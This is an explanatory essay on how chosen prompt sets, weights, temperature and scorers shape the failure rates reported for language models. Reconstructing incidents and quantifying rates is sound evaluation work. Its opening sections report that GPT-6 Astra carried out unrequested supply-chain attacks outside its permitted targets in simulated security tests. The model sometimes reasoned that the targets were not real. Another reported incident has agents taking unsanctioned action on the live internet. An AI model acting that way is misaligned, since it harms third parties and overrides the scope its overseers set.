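# Choosing the prompts that define a language model's failure rate

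## What a failure rate is a rate of

A language model takes in text and produces more text, usually with some randomness, so it can handle the same request properly once and badly the next time. Testers therefore measure its failure rate, which is the share of runs, over a stated set of inputs and settings, in which the model does a stated bad thing. A run is one sampled response or, for a model working as an agent that uses software tools to do a job, one full episode of work. Developers and public bodies use failure rates to compare models, to decide whether to release one, and to judge after an accident whether it is likely to happen again. Someone has to choose the set of inputs, and that choice can change the rate several hundredfold even when the model stays the same.

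### A published rate and its conditions

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, published a rate of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Before the model's public release, AISI tested it in simulated security exercises, each with a target that the model had permission to attack. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack outside the exercise, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack targets one piece of software to reach the people and systems that depend on it. In the same test, the rate was 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5.

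The figure was measured under many specific conditions. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, had a language model write 100 scenarios and gave it guidance on which kinds were likely to bring the behavior out. In these scenarios the tested model faced a hard security puzzle, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of every action, so the tested model could not affect any real system. The team ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns and the tested model's reasoning effort at its maximum. The scorer (the rule, person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure) was a language model with detailed instructions, and researchers checked its judgments against their own.

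OpenAI also surrounds the model with classifiers, separate filters that should block this sort of activity before it starts. AISI ran the test with them off because it wanted to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes, according to its report *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Souly and colleagues think the safeguards would likely have stopped much of what they saw. AISI's later *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which used a different exercise, gives the general warning that results with safeguards disabled do not reflect performance with them on, as in public deployment.

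Several other conditions also affect the failure rate. On the ten scenarios that had brought out the behavior most often in early testing, the model failed in 26 of 50 runs, or 52%. When the team added a sentence to the user's message in these ten saying that anything not on the list of permitted targets was off limits, the count fell to 4 of 49. Some runs used up their budget while the model was still stuck at an early step, so a longer test would probably have produced a higher rate. The rate also depends on the definition of failure. The 29.2% counts only runs that reached the most severe stage, an attempt to plant malicious code in someone else's project. Counting any effect outside the exercise would have produced at least as many failures.

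The 29% figure is a rate over a set of difficult situations that AISI built to resemble recent real incidents, run under particular settings. This doesn't make it wrong, but the figure doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra attacks somebody in 29% of its conversations, because its conversations as a whole are a different set of inputs from the one AISI used.

### From an input to a probability

A model's input is everything it receives before it responds. Besides the user's latest message, the input usually includes a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), a list of tools the model may use, and the conversation history. Software joins these parts into one long sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments.

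The user's message can be a small fraction of the text that shapes a model's response. In one of the inputs that Souly and colleagues reproduce, the standing instructions describe a competition in which the solver must find a hidden string of text, and they urge the solver to keep trying when a first approach fails. The model has two tools, one for running commands and one for submitting an answer. The user's message is a single paragraph that names a target and lists which parts of the network are in scope and which are out. After it comes a several-page summary of earlier work, of the kind that agent software writes when a history has grown too long for the model to hold. The summary records about twenty lines of attack, nearly all of which failed. Someone asked for the model's prompt would probably give only the user's paragraph.

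From the whole sequence the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws a token according to those probabilities and appends it to the sequence. Then the model computes again, with the new token now part of what it reads. The sampling settings, temperature and the other parameters that govern the draw, can sharpen or flatten the odds at each step. For a response y made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the chance of the whole is the product of the chances of its parts:

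P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

An input x therefore determines the probability of every possible response from the model. The scorer classifies each response as a failure or not. The per-input failure probability, p(x), is the sum of the probabilities of all the failures. It is the chance that the model fails when given that exact input under fixed sampling settings.

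Nobody can compute that sum directly because there are far too many possible responses. Investigators estimate p(x) by running the same input repeatedly and recording the fraction of runs that fail. A few runs give only a rough estimate for any single input. If the true probability is 30%, five runs will show no failures about one time in six.

When an agent uses a tool, the result joins the sequence and affects the next step, so p(x) for an agent depends on how its surroundings respond as well as on the model. In AISI's test, a language model generated the surroundings and occasionally made mistakes. GPT-6 Astra spotted some of them, and it sometimes gave as a reason for attacking that its targets weren't real. Souly and colleagues call this the main limitation of their results and do not claim to know how much it raised the rate.

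A failure rate averages p(x) over many inputs:

R = Σ w(x) p(x)

Here w(x) is the weight of input x. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The prompt neighborhood is the set of inputs that an investigator counts as the same situation, together with their weights.

Once someone has fixed the sampling settings, the scorer and the behavior of any tools, p(x) is a property of the model, and people who disagree about it can settle the matter by running the input more times. The investigator chooses the weights, and no number of runs will reveal them, because the model contains no record of how much one input should count relative to another. The investigator also chooses the settings and the scorer. People usually recognize those as choices, but they can set the weights without noticing when they list test prompts and take a plain average. A plain average gives every prompt on the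 list the same weight and every other prompt a weight of zero.

AISI's test weighted every scenario equally, because each had five runs. An average failure rate of 29% could come from 100 scenarios that each fail 29% of the time, or from 29 that always fail and 71 that never do. The 52% rate on the ten scenarios from early testing suggests something in between, with real differences from one scenario to the next.

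### One topic, three correct rates

An invented example shows how much a result can depend on the weights alone. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation, and an investigator then sorts every conversation on the same topic into three groups. Group A contains conversations with the incident's wording and a similar long history. Group B contains those with the same request in other words. Group C contains all other requests on the topic.

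| Group | Share of conversations | Failure probability | Conversations per million | Expected failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 40% | 1,000 | 400 |
| B | 4.9% | 1% | 49,000 | 490 |
| C | 95% | 0.01% | 950,000 | 95 |

An investigator who counts only group A as the situation finds 400 failures in 1,000 conversations, a rate of 40%. An investigator who counts both A and B finds 890 failures in 50,000 conversations, or about 1.8%. In the formula, A now has a weight of 2% and B a weight of 98%, so the rate is 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0178. Counting all three groups gives 985 failures in a million conversations, or about 0.1%.

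All three figures are correct, although the largest is about 400 times the smallest. They describe the same model with the same per-input probabilities, and the differences are not due to measurement error. A newspaper could truthfully report the first figure and the developer could respond with the third.

Prompts in group B fail only 1% of the time, but they produce more failures than group A because group B is much larger. A fix that eliminated failures only on the incident's own wording would remove 400 failures per million and leave 585. The 40% rate shows an engineer where the failure is easiest to reproduce, but not that most of the harm comes from other prompts.

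The failure rate depends on the proportions in which prompts are sampled as well as on which prompts are in the neighborhood. An investigator who agreed that A and B together make up the situation, but tested a hundred prompts from each and averaged the results, would report about 20.5%. The 1.8% came from the same two groups in their natural proportions.

Weights can also decide which of two models looks safer. The difference between two models' rates is Σ w(x)[p₁(x) − p₂(x)]. A model that fails more often on every input has the higher rate under any weights, but if each model is worse on some inputs, the order depends on the weights. For example, a second invented model fails 5% of the time in group A, 1% in group B and 0.1% in group C. It fails one-eighth as often as the first model in group A, but about 50% more often over all conversations, with 1,490 failures per million against 985.

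GPT-6 Astra's published record contains a reversal that may be of this kind. AISI found that Astra broke out of scope far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's launch figures ranked the two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, on the blog of the security vendor Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures for going beyond an authorized target as 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. In the system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, and mentions a simulation that drew on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's safety overview also reports that in realistic browsing and professional settings, Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as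 making unauthorized transactions or getting around controls.

AISI and OpenAI may well both be right about what they measured. AISI built hard exercises around a known kind of incident, while at least some of OpenAI's evaluations used tasks closer to everyday work, and a model could improve on those tasks while getting worse on AISI's exercises. The results may also differ because the two bodies counted different acts as failures. In addition, AISI found that Astra remarked on signs of simulation more often than the earlier models did, which might account for part of the rise in AISI's figures. A buyer who read only one of the two comparisons would still think the ranking more settled than it is.

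### Fluke or tendency

After an accident, people ask whether it was a fluke or something the model tends to do. They seldom ask for a weighted average. AISI faced a real case in July 2026. According to its account of the incident, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which it tests hacking ability, and ran seven models on them for a total of 122 runs. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of this activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for some.

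Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that is the frequency across all seven models, most of which were neither of the two named. If each model had an equal share of the runs, it had about 17. Mythos 5 produced a majority of the ten bad runs, which means at least six, so its own frequency would be a third or more. An investigator could narrow the class further, to that model's runs on one of the two ranges, or widen it to every security test that AISI has ever run. Widening it to everything that anyone has ever asked Mythos 5 to do would bring the frequency close to zero. One argument against that widest class is that neither model was commercially available in the configuration that AISI tested. The incident belongs to all of these classes, so how likely it was depends on which one the investigator picks.

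Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of cases in which we measure how often something happens, to estimate its probability in a single case. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), Venn observed that any individual thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. These classes can have quite different frequencies. In his example, which uses figures he admitted were fanciful, nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, and nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. For John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, the two statistics support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

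Records on consumptive Englishmen would help, but Smith also has an age, a trade and a family history. Each added detail makes the class more like Smith but smaller, until it contains only Smith, who has not yet made the journey. An insurer pricing a life policy stops adding details at some point, and another insurer may reasonably stop at a different one.

Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem is not limited to accounts that treat probability as a frequency. Other accounts, including those that treat it as a degree of belief or a physical propensity, face their own versions, and those that seem to avoid the problem provide too little to guide anyone's reasoning. Hájek distinguished the metaphysical problem of what an event's probability really is from the epistemological problem of which condition should guide a person who has to make a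 decision. He thought the metaphysical problem dissolves once people accept that a probability always relates an event to a condition. "The probability that Smith is harmed" is therefore incomplete without a condition such as "given that he is an Englishman". Hájek conceded that his proposal does not solve the epistemological problem.

The same division fits failure rates closely. Writing R as a function of the weights specifies what the failure rate is a rate of, and the three figures in the invented example no longer seem to conflict. However, the investigator still has to tell somebody whether to withdraw the model.

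Language models differ from John Smith in one important respect. An investigator who has kept the complete input can run it a thousand times and count the failures, but nobody can send Smith to Madeira a thousand times. The narrowest class, which for Smith has one member and no data, can for a model have as much data as the investigator is willing to pay for. Repeated runs therefore solve part of the problem, but not all of it.

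An incident can be a fluke in two ways. The model may have sampled an unlikely output, as when an input fails once in ten thousand runs and the incident was that one run. Or the input itself may be rare, as when the exact text fails 40% of the time but hardly anyone will ever send it, or anything much like it, again. Running the incident's input repeatedly can rule the first kind of fluke in or out, but not the second, which depends on other inputs and how much they should count. The second is usually what people most want to know about, because an input with pages of history behind it will almost never recur word for word.

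People who measure language models have dealt with this in five ways, mostly through how they collect prompts and without declaring a position, and one team may use several in a single study. The first puts all the weight on the exact input the model received, in the spirit of Hans Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The second counts every wording with the same meaning, so it spreads the weight over paraphrases, which are rewordings meant to keep the request and its facts unchanged. The third uses the deployment distribution, which weights each input by how often the model receives it in practice. The fourth, known as elicitation, searches a wide range of prompts for inputs with a high p(x) and gives less importance to how common those inputs are. The fifth reports how the rate changes with the history, the system prompt or the apparent user, instead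 of giving a single figure.

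## The view that only the exact input counts

The smallest prompt neighborhood contains one input, the complete sequence of tokens the model received when it failed. That input has a weight of 1 and every other input has a weight of 0, so the failure rate R equals p(x), the per-input failure probability. To estimate it after an incident, an investigator restores the original system prompt, tools, history, final message and sampling settings, then runs the model many times.

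The main attraction of this view is that the investigator doesn't have to judge which inputs are similar. A developer and a critic can easily agree on whether two pieces of text are identical, but any larger neighborhood includes inputs that the model never received in the incident, and they can disagree about whether those belong. Reruns of the exact input also show whether it was dangerous, which people want to know straight after an accident. If 900 of 1,000 reruns fail, the developer can't blame the incident on an unlucky draw.

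### Reichenbach's rule

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule is to choose a class that is both narrow and backed by reliable statistics. These two requirements usually conflict, as they did for John Smith.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate the conflict with a puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attended and 10 of them paid. Ten of the attendees were former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred, one of the attendees, is both a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% if he counts as an attendee, 10% if he counts as a former Boy Scout and 33% if he counts as a Canadian. Reichenbach's rule favors the class of Canadian former Boy Scouts, but Alfred is its only member, so there are no statistics for it.

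More data of the same kind would not remove the difficulty. Roth and Tolbert explain that an observer never sees Alfred's own probability, only averages over groups large enough to sample. When two groups overlap and neither contains the other, their averages can differ, and the data give no general way to choose between them. The philosopher Wesley Salmon set a stricter standard, accepting a class only if no further division of it would change the probability. Checking this would require trying every possible division, which is impossible with finite data or computation.

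Roth and Tolbert do find a remedy for people who make many predictions. If two forecasting models disagree about many individuals, those individuals form a new class with enough members to test, and the test will show that at least one of the models is wrong about that class. This doesn't help with a single case such as Alfred's.

An incident with a language model is also a single case, but one restriction in Roth and Tolbert's definition doesn't apply to it. They assume that the observer can sample from the population but can't measure the probability for one fixed individual. An investigator who can rerun a saved input can measure that probability, so the narrowest class has the reliable statistics it usually lacks.

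The investigator does need the records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, say that reconstructing an incident requires the complete inputs to the model, the exact model version, the temperature and random seeds, the state of any tools, and access to the system itself. When they wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing. Outsiders usually have much less information. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reported incidents with AI agents and found that the reports seldom give the model version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful act.

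Agents are harder to rerun than chatbots because the web page or database that an agent acted on has probably changed since. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids this problem by using a simulated back office for an online retailer. The software repeats every recorded action from the beginning and checks that each tool returns the same result, byte for byte, before it lets the agent continue. An investigator of a real incident can do this only if someone saved the state of the tools.

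### What stays random

Identical text can still produce different responses, and the temperature T controls how much they vary. To turn scores into probabilities, the software divides each score by T, raises the number e to that power, and divides each result by the total. If only two tokens are in contention and their scores differ by d, the probability of the lower-scoring token is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(d/T))

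Suppose the scores differ by 3 and the lower-scoring token would start a harmful action. The table shows that token's probability at one step, and the chance that the model draws it at least once in an episode with 20 independent choices of this kind.

| Temperature | Probability at one step | Chance of at least one in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 11.9% | 92% |

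An investigator who reran this episode at a temperature of 0.5 instead of the original 1 would find less than a tenth of the true rate. A lower temperature doesn't always make a model safer, though. If the harmful token had the higher score, its probability would be 95.3% at a temperature of 1 and 99.75% at 0.5. An investigator might use a temperature of 0, at which the software always takes the top-scoring token, to get repeatable results. The measured failure rate would then be 0% instead of 4.7% in the first case, and 100% instead of 95.3% in the second.

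The same input might not give the same result anyway. Temperature 0 makes the output deterministic only in theory, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out. The output usually varies because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which the server adds the numbers for each request. Sending the same text twice can therefore give tokens slightly different scores, which can swap the top two if they are almost tied.

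*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test of this on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The model answered the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different responses. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 responses put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", and more differences followed. When the company rewrote the low-level calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time to process a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42.

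*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that results at temperature 0 change with the type and number of processors as well as with batch size, and that calculating with more digits greatly reduces the problem. For runs above temperature 0, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between about 0.2 and 0.8. A rerun on different hardware is therefore most likely to give a misleading rate when the probability of the harmful choice was already close to one half.

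Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often repeated runs of the same prompt give different results. Larsen tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that start the random draw) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. When only the seed varied, 13% to 24% of requests received more than one label at temperature 1, and 5% to 12% did even at temperature 0.

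Some of that variation came from the scorer. At temperature 0, one of the models, Qwen 2.5, gave the same response all five times to 154 of the requests, yet Claude labeled those identical responses inconsistently for 9 of them. The average share of requests with mixed results also falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals. But five seeds can easily miss a rare failure.

Larsen's models were small and the requests came with no system prompt or history, so the percentages may not hold for today's largest models or for long conversations. But responses to some requests probably still vary more than responses to others in those settings. Roughly three-quarters of Larsen's requests got the same label all 20 times, so one run would have been enough to find that label. Requests for copyrighted text were far less stable. In a closer study of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of those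 requests had fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agree. Nobody can tell from a single failure whether the request that caused it would get the same label every time.

This randomness weakens the claim that using the exact input requires no judgment, because the investigator still has to decide what to hold fixed besides the text. Fixing the random seed, the hardware and the batch size as well would make every run give the same output. If the input failed under those settings, its failure probability would be 1. This class is narrower than the exact input and its statistics are perfectly reliable, so it seems to be the right choice under Reichenbach's rule, but it shows only that the incident happened. Investigators let the random draw vary because the next user will get a new one. That is a good reason, but it concerns future use of the model rather than which class is narrowest.

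### No failures in a thousand runs

Even if the model never fails in n runs of the same input, its failure probability on that input could still be above zero. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which limits how large p could plausibly be. *Efficient Prediction of pass@𝑘 Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses the complement, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a prompt succeeds, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

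To find an upper bound, the investigator looks for the value of p at which a clean record would be a surprise, which by convention means a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. If the true probability were higher, the investigator would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

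Small tests give weak bounds. Wang and colleagues use a slightly different formula and calculate that the rate of harm could still be as high as about 20% after 15 sessions without harm, and about 11% after 30. The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for very few runs, so the exact equation is better. AISI ran each of its scenarios for GPT-6 Astra five times, and five clean runs would rule out only probabilities above about 45%. Showing that an input fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million clean runs.

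The calculation also assumes that the scorer catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound after 1,000 runs doubles to 0.6%.

Most importantly, the bound covers only that input. A thousand runs of one prompt without a failure put no limit on the failure probability of a prompt that differs by one word. If an investigator instead draws 1,000 prompts at random from a larger set, runs each once and sees no failures, 3/n again gives 0.3%, but this is a bound on the average failure rate over the set. Individual prompts in the set could still fail every time. If a report gives only the number of runs, readers cannot tell which of these two quantities the bound applies to.

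If an investigator reruns the input from a real incident a thousand times and sees no failure, that also needs an explanation, since the model did fail once. The original failure may have been a very unlikely response, or the reconstruction may have left something out, so that the investigator was running a slightly different input. Wang and colleagues ran into this second problem when they rebuilt incidents from public reports. In 12 of their 108 replications, they never reproduced the harm. Seven of those 12 involved destructive commands or cloud systems, and the reports described the harmful command but little of the session that led up to it.

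### Objections to stopping at one input

The most obvious objection is that the exact-input rate, though precise, describes an input that almost certainly no one will send again. Even a short question rarely comes with the same system prompt, tools and history as before. If the system prompt includes the date, a user who repeats a message word for word the next day sends a different input.

Counting only the exact input also lets a developer reduce the failure rate to zero by adding a filter that blocks the incident's text and nothing else. A user who changed a single word would still get the old behavior. A critic who says this isn't a real repair has to argue that the changed input is still the same situation, which is the judgment of similarity that the exact input was supposed to avoid. The exact-input rate gives no information about how much the rate varies across rewordings, which has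 to be measured separately.

Another problem is that the investigator chose the input because it had failed, and inputs chosen this way are not typical. In the invented example with groups A, B and C, someone who picks one of the 985 expected failures at random has a 41% chance of picking from group A, which makes up only 0.1% of conversations. If every input in a group has the same failure probability, the average rate that this person will find on rerunning the input is

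(400 × 0.40 + 490 × 0.01 + 95 × 0.0001) / 985 ≈ 16.7%

The rate over all conversations is about 0.1%, so the figure from the reruns is roughly 170 times too high as an estimate of the model's general failure rate. The investigator measured correctly, but inputs with a high failure probability produce more than their share of incidents.

Judging a failure by its exact input alone can also make a problem look smaller than it is. Suppose a model receives a million different inputs and has a 0.01% chance of failing on each. It will fail about 100 times. An investigator who reruns any one of the failed inputs 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. Each incident looks like a fluke when examined alone, but the model will keep producing them at a steady rate. Kazdan and colleagues stress the importance of predicting rare behavior because developers serve hundreds of millions of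 users a day.

### Rare draws and near-certain responses

These objections show that the exact-input rate can't serve as the model's failure rate in general. It can still show whether a response to that input was a rare draw or nearly certain, which an average over many inputs can't do.

A few runs are enough to tell an input that almost always fails from one that almost never does. If an input fails 90% of the time, the chance that five reruns all succeed is 1 in 100,000. If it fails once in 10,000 runs, the chance of even one failure in five is about 1 in 2,000. Hundreds or thousands of runs are needed only for a precise estimate of the failure rate or a low upper bound on it.

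Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on agents. They took 208 sessions in which one of five current models had caused harm in a simulated version of a reported incident. They cut each session at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times, with everything before it unchanged. They counted a session as a rare slip if the model caused harm in fewer than three of the five reruns and in none of three further reruns. Only 14 of the 208 sessions qualified, and nine of those came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In at least 160 sessions, the model caused harm again in three or more of the five reruns. Bad luck at that step is therefore a poor explanation for most of these failures. The 208 sessions overrepresent inputs with high failure probabilities, for the same reason that group A produced so many failures, but so do the incidents that investigators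 are asked to explain.

Wang and colleagues' result depends on where they started the reruns. An agent's input grows with each step, so "the exact input" can mean the text at the start of the task or the text just before the harmful act, and the failure rates for the two can be very different. If an agent reaches a certain point in one session out of 50 and then fails 90% of the time, reruns from that point give a rate of 90%, while full reruns from the start give about 1.8% by that route. An engineer can use the 90% figure to diagnose the last step, but someone who wants to know how often the task goes badly needs the 1.8% figure.

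Canale and Soulis had small models work through generated tasks in their simulated back office. After each clean failure, they gave the model two more attempts from the beginning of the task. They classed 78 of 124 such failures as systematic, meaning that the model had failed at least two of its three attempts. This test is looser than it sounds, because the original failure counts as one of the two. If a model fails a task only 30% of the time, it still has a 51% chance of failing at least one of the two further attempts. Canale and Soulis then replayed each of the 78 runs five times from just before its first irreversible action, and kept the 62 in which the model recovered no more than once. An investigator who wants an unbiased estimate of p(x) should likewise count only the reruns and not the original incident.

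## The view that every wording with the same meaning counts

A filter that blocks only the exact prompt from one incident is a poor fix, because the next user will phrase the request differently. An investigator who accepts this has to treat reworded prompts as the same situation. On this view, the prompt neighborhood contains every paraphrase of the incident's prompt, and the failure rate is an average over all of them.

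The argument for averaging is that a user's wording is mostly accidental. Someone who typed "cancel my last order" could as easily have typed "please call off the order I just placed", and would have expected the same result. If the model fails on only one of these, the exact-input rate depends on a detail the user hardly thought about and the next user probably won't repeat, while the average describes how the model handles the request across wordings.

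Investigators usually give each of m paraphrases the same weight, so

R = [p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(xₘ)] / m

If they draw the m wordings at random from a large pool and run each one n times, the square of the standard error of their estimate is

V/m + N/(mn)

V is the variance of the failure probability between wordings, and N is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), which measures the randomness within a single wording. Extra runs of the same wording reduce only the N term. Suppose failure probabilities average 10% and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between wordings. Splitting 1,000 runs evenly among 10 wordings gives a standard error of about 3.3 points, while running 1,000 wordings once each gives just under 1 point. However, one run per wording can't show which wordings are dangerous.

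### Early tests of prompt sensitivity

Most of the evidence on rewording comes from tests of accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. A wrong answer counts as a failure in these tests, so 90% accuracy is a 10% failure rate. Researchers usually put each question into a template, which is fixed text that gives the instructions and has a slot for the question. When changing the template or wording changes the results, they call this prompt sensitivity.

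*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes two early studies of the effect. In one, Sclar and colleagues (2023) tested several open models on a large collection of language tasks, making small changes to the format of prompt templates that included a few worked examples. Accuracy differed by as much as 76 points between the best and worst formats. A format that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another.

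Mizrahi and colleagues (2023) varied the wording of instructions on a much larger scale. They tested 11 open models on 15 difficult tasks, with 136 to 188 templates per task, and 16 open models on 10 simple language tasks, with 226 to 259 templates per task. The models' rankings under different templates often agreed only weakly or moderately, so a developer who tried enough templates could find one that made its own model look better. Mizrahi and colleagues recommended comparing models on summary figures such as the average over many templates.

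### How PromptEval estimates a distribution

Running hundreds of templates takes a lot of computation. MMLU, a standard test, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, so 100 templates would require about 1.4 million responses from each model. Polo and colleagues designed PromptEval, a method that estimates the results from a small fraction of those responses.

PromptEval starts from a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question. A cell contains 1 if the model answers that question correctly under that template and 0 if it doesn't. A template's score is the average of its row. PromptEval runs only some of the cells. At each step it picks a template with the fewest runs so far, then a question with the fewest runs, so that the runs cover the grid evenly.

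It then fits a statistical model that comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of students from the difficulty of exam questions. Here the template takes the place of the student. Each template i has a number θᵢ for how much it helps, each question j has a number βⱼ for how hard it is, and the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

The chance is 50% when the two numbers are equal, 73% when θ is larger by 1, and 88% when it is larger by 2. The fitted values are the ones that make the observed results most likely. A template that happened to be tested on hard questions isn't rated lower for it, because results from other templates show that those questions are hard. In the more accurate versions of the method, θ depends on features of the template's text, so results from one template also inform the estimates for similar ones.

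The fitted model fills in the empty cells. Suppose the language model has answered 20 of 100 questions using one template and got 15 right, and the fitted model predicts an average of 70% on the other 80. The template's estimated score is (15 + 56) / 100 = 71%. PromptEval does this for every template and sorts the scores, which gives a distribution. The median is the middle score, and only about one template in twenty scores below the 5th percentile.

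Polo and colleagues compared PromptEval with averaging the observed cells in each row. With 200 responses spread over 100 templates, each template has only two, so averaging can only give a template a score of 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval usually estimated the median well from 200 responses, but needed more for the extremes. On MMLU, twice as many responses as an ordinary single-template test uses were enough for accurate estimates across 100 templates.

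They also ran all 100 templates on 15 open models. Within a single MMLU subject, a model's score typically differed by about 10 points between its best and worst templates. The gap was much smaller for scores averaged over all subjects, and Llama 3 70B came first under every template.

An investigator could build the same grid with harmful requests in the columns and failures in the cells. But PromptEval assumes that a template helps or hurts by the same amount on every question, as measured by θ. That assumption would fail for a wording that is harmless with most requests and dangerous with one. PromptEval would predict an unremarkable result for the dangerous combination unless it had run that cell.

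### Means, percentiles and worst cases

Investigators can summarize a distribution over wordings in several ways, and the results can differ widely when failures are rare. For example, an investigator might have 100 paraphrases of one request, of which 90 fail 0.1% of the time, eight fail 5% of the time, and two fail 60% of the time. The 5th percentile of accuracy corresponds to the 95th percentile of failure, because low accuracy means a high failure rate.

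| Summary | Failure rate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | A typical wording |
| Mean | 1.7% | A wording picked at random from the pool |
| 95th percentile | 5% | An unlucky choice of wording |
| Worst case | 60% | The most dangerous wording in the pool |

The mean is the right figure for predicting the number of failures if users choose each wording about as often as it appears in the pool. Two wordings account for 1.2 of its 1.7 points, so it is a poor guide to what most users will see. For consumer products, Polo and colleagues suggest using the 5th percentile of accuracy to measure the service that someone unskilled at writing prompts might get.

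The worst case is the natural figure for anyone worried about a single catastrophic failure, but it depends on how many wordings the investigator tried. If 2% of all possible wordings are dangerous, a pool of 12 wordings has a 22% chance of containing at least one, and a pool of 100 has an 87% chance. Worst cases from pools of different sizes are therefore not comparable. Chance also inflates the worst case. If 100 wordings all have a true failure probability of 10% and the investigator runs each 20 times, at least one will almost certainly fail five or more times, an apparent rate of at least 25%. Running the worst wording again and estimating its rate from the new runs alone would correct this.

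### Whether the scorer creates the sensitivity

In the early studies, a large drop in accuracy could mean that the model had answered incorrectly or that the scorer had failed to recognize correct answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring errors caused much of the effect. They tested four small open models and three models from OpenAI and Google on six sets of questions. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, wrote 12 templates that changed the instructions and answer format but not the questions.

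Hua and colleagues scored the responses with both a rigid scorer and a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On multiple-choice questions, the rigid scorer checked which option the tested model gave the highest probability, without reading a written answer. On most of the open-ended questions, it extracted an answer by fixed rules and compared it with the correct one. Gemini received the question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether the two answers meant the same thing.

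The choice of scorer greatly affected how much results varied between templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates under the rigid scorer, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the language-model judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Hua and colleagues also measured how consistent the ranking of the four open models was across templates, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation. Switching from the rigid scorer to the judge raised consistency from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, and from 0.15 to 0.50 on a set of very hard science questions. On math problems, the rule-based scorer could recognize equivalent expressions, and its results were as stable as the judge's.

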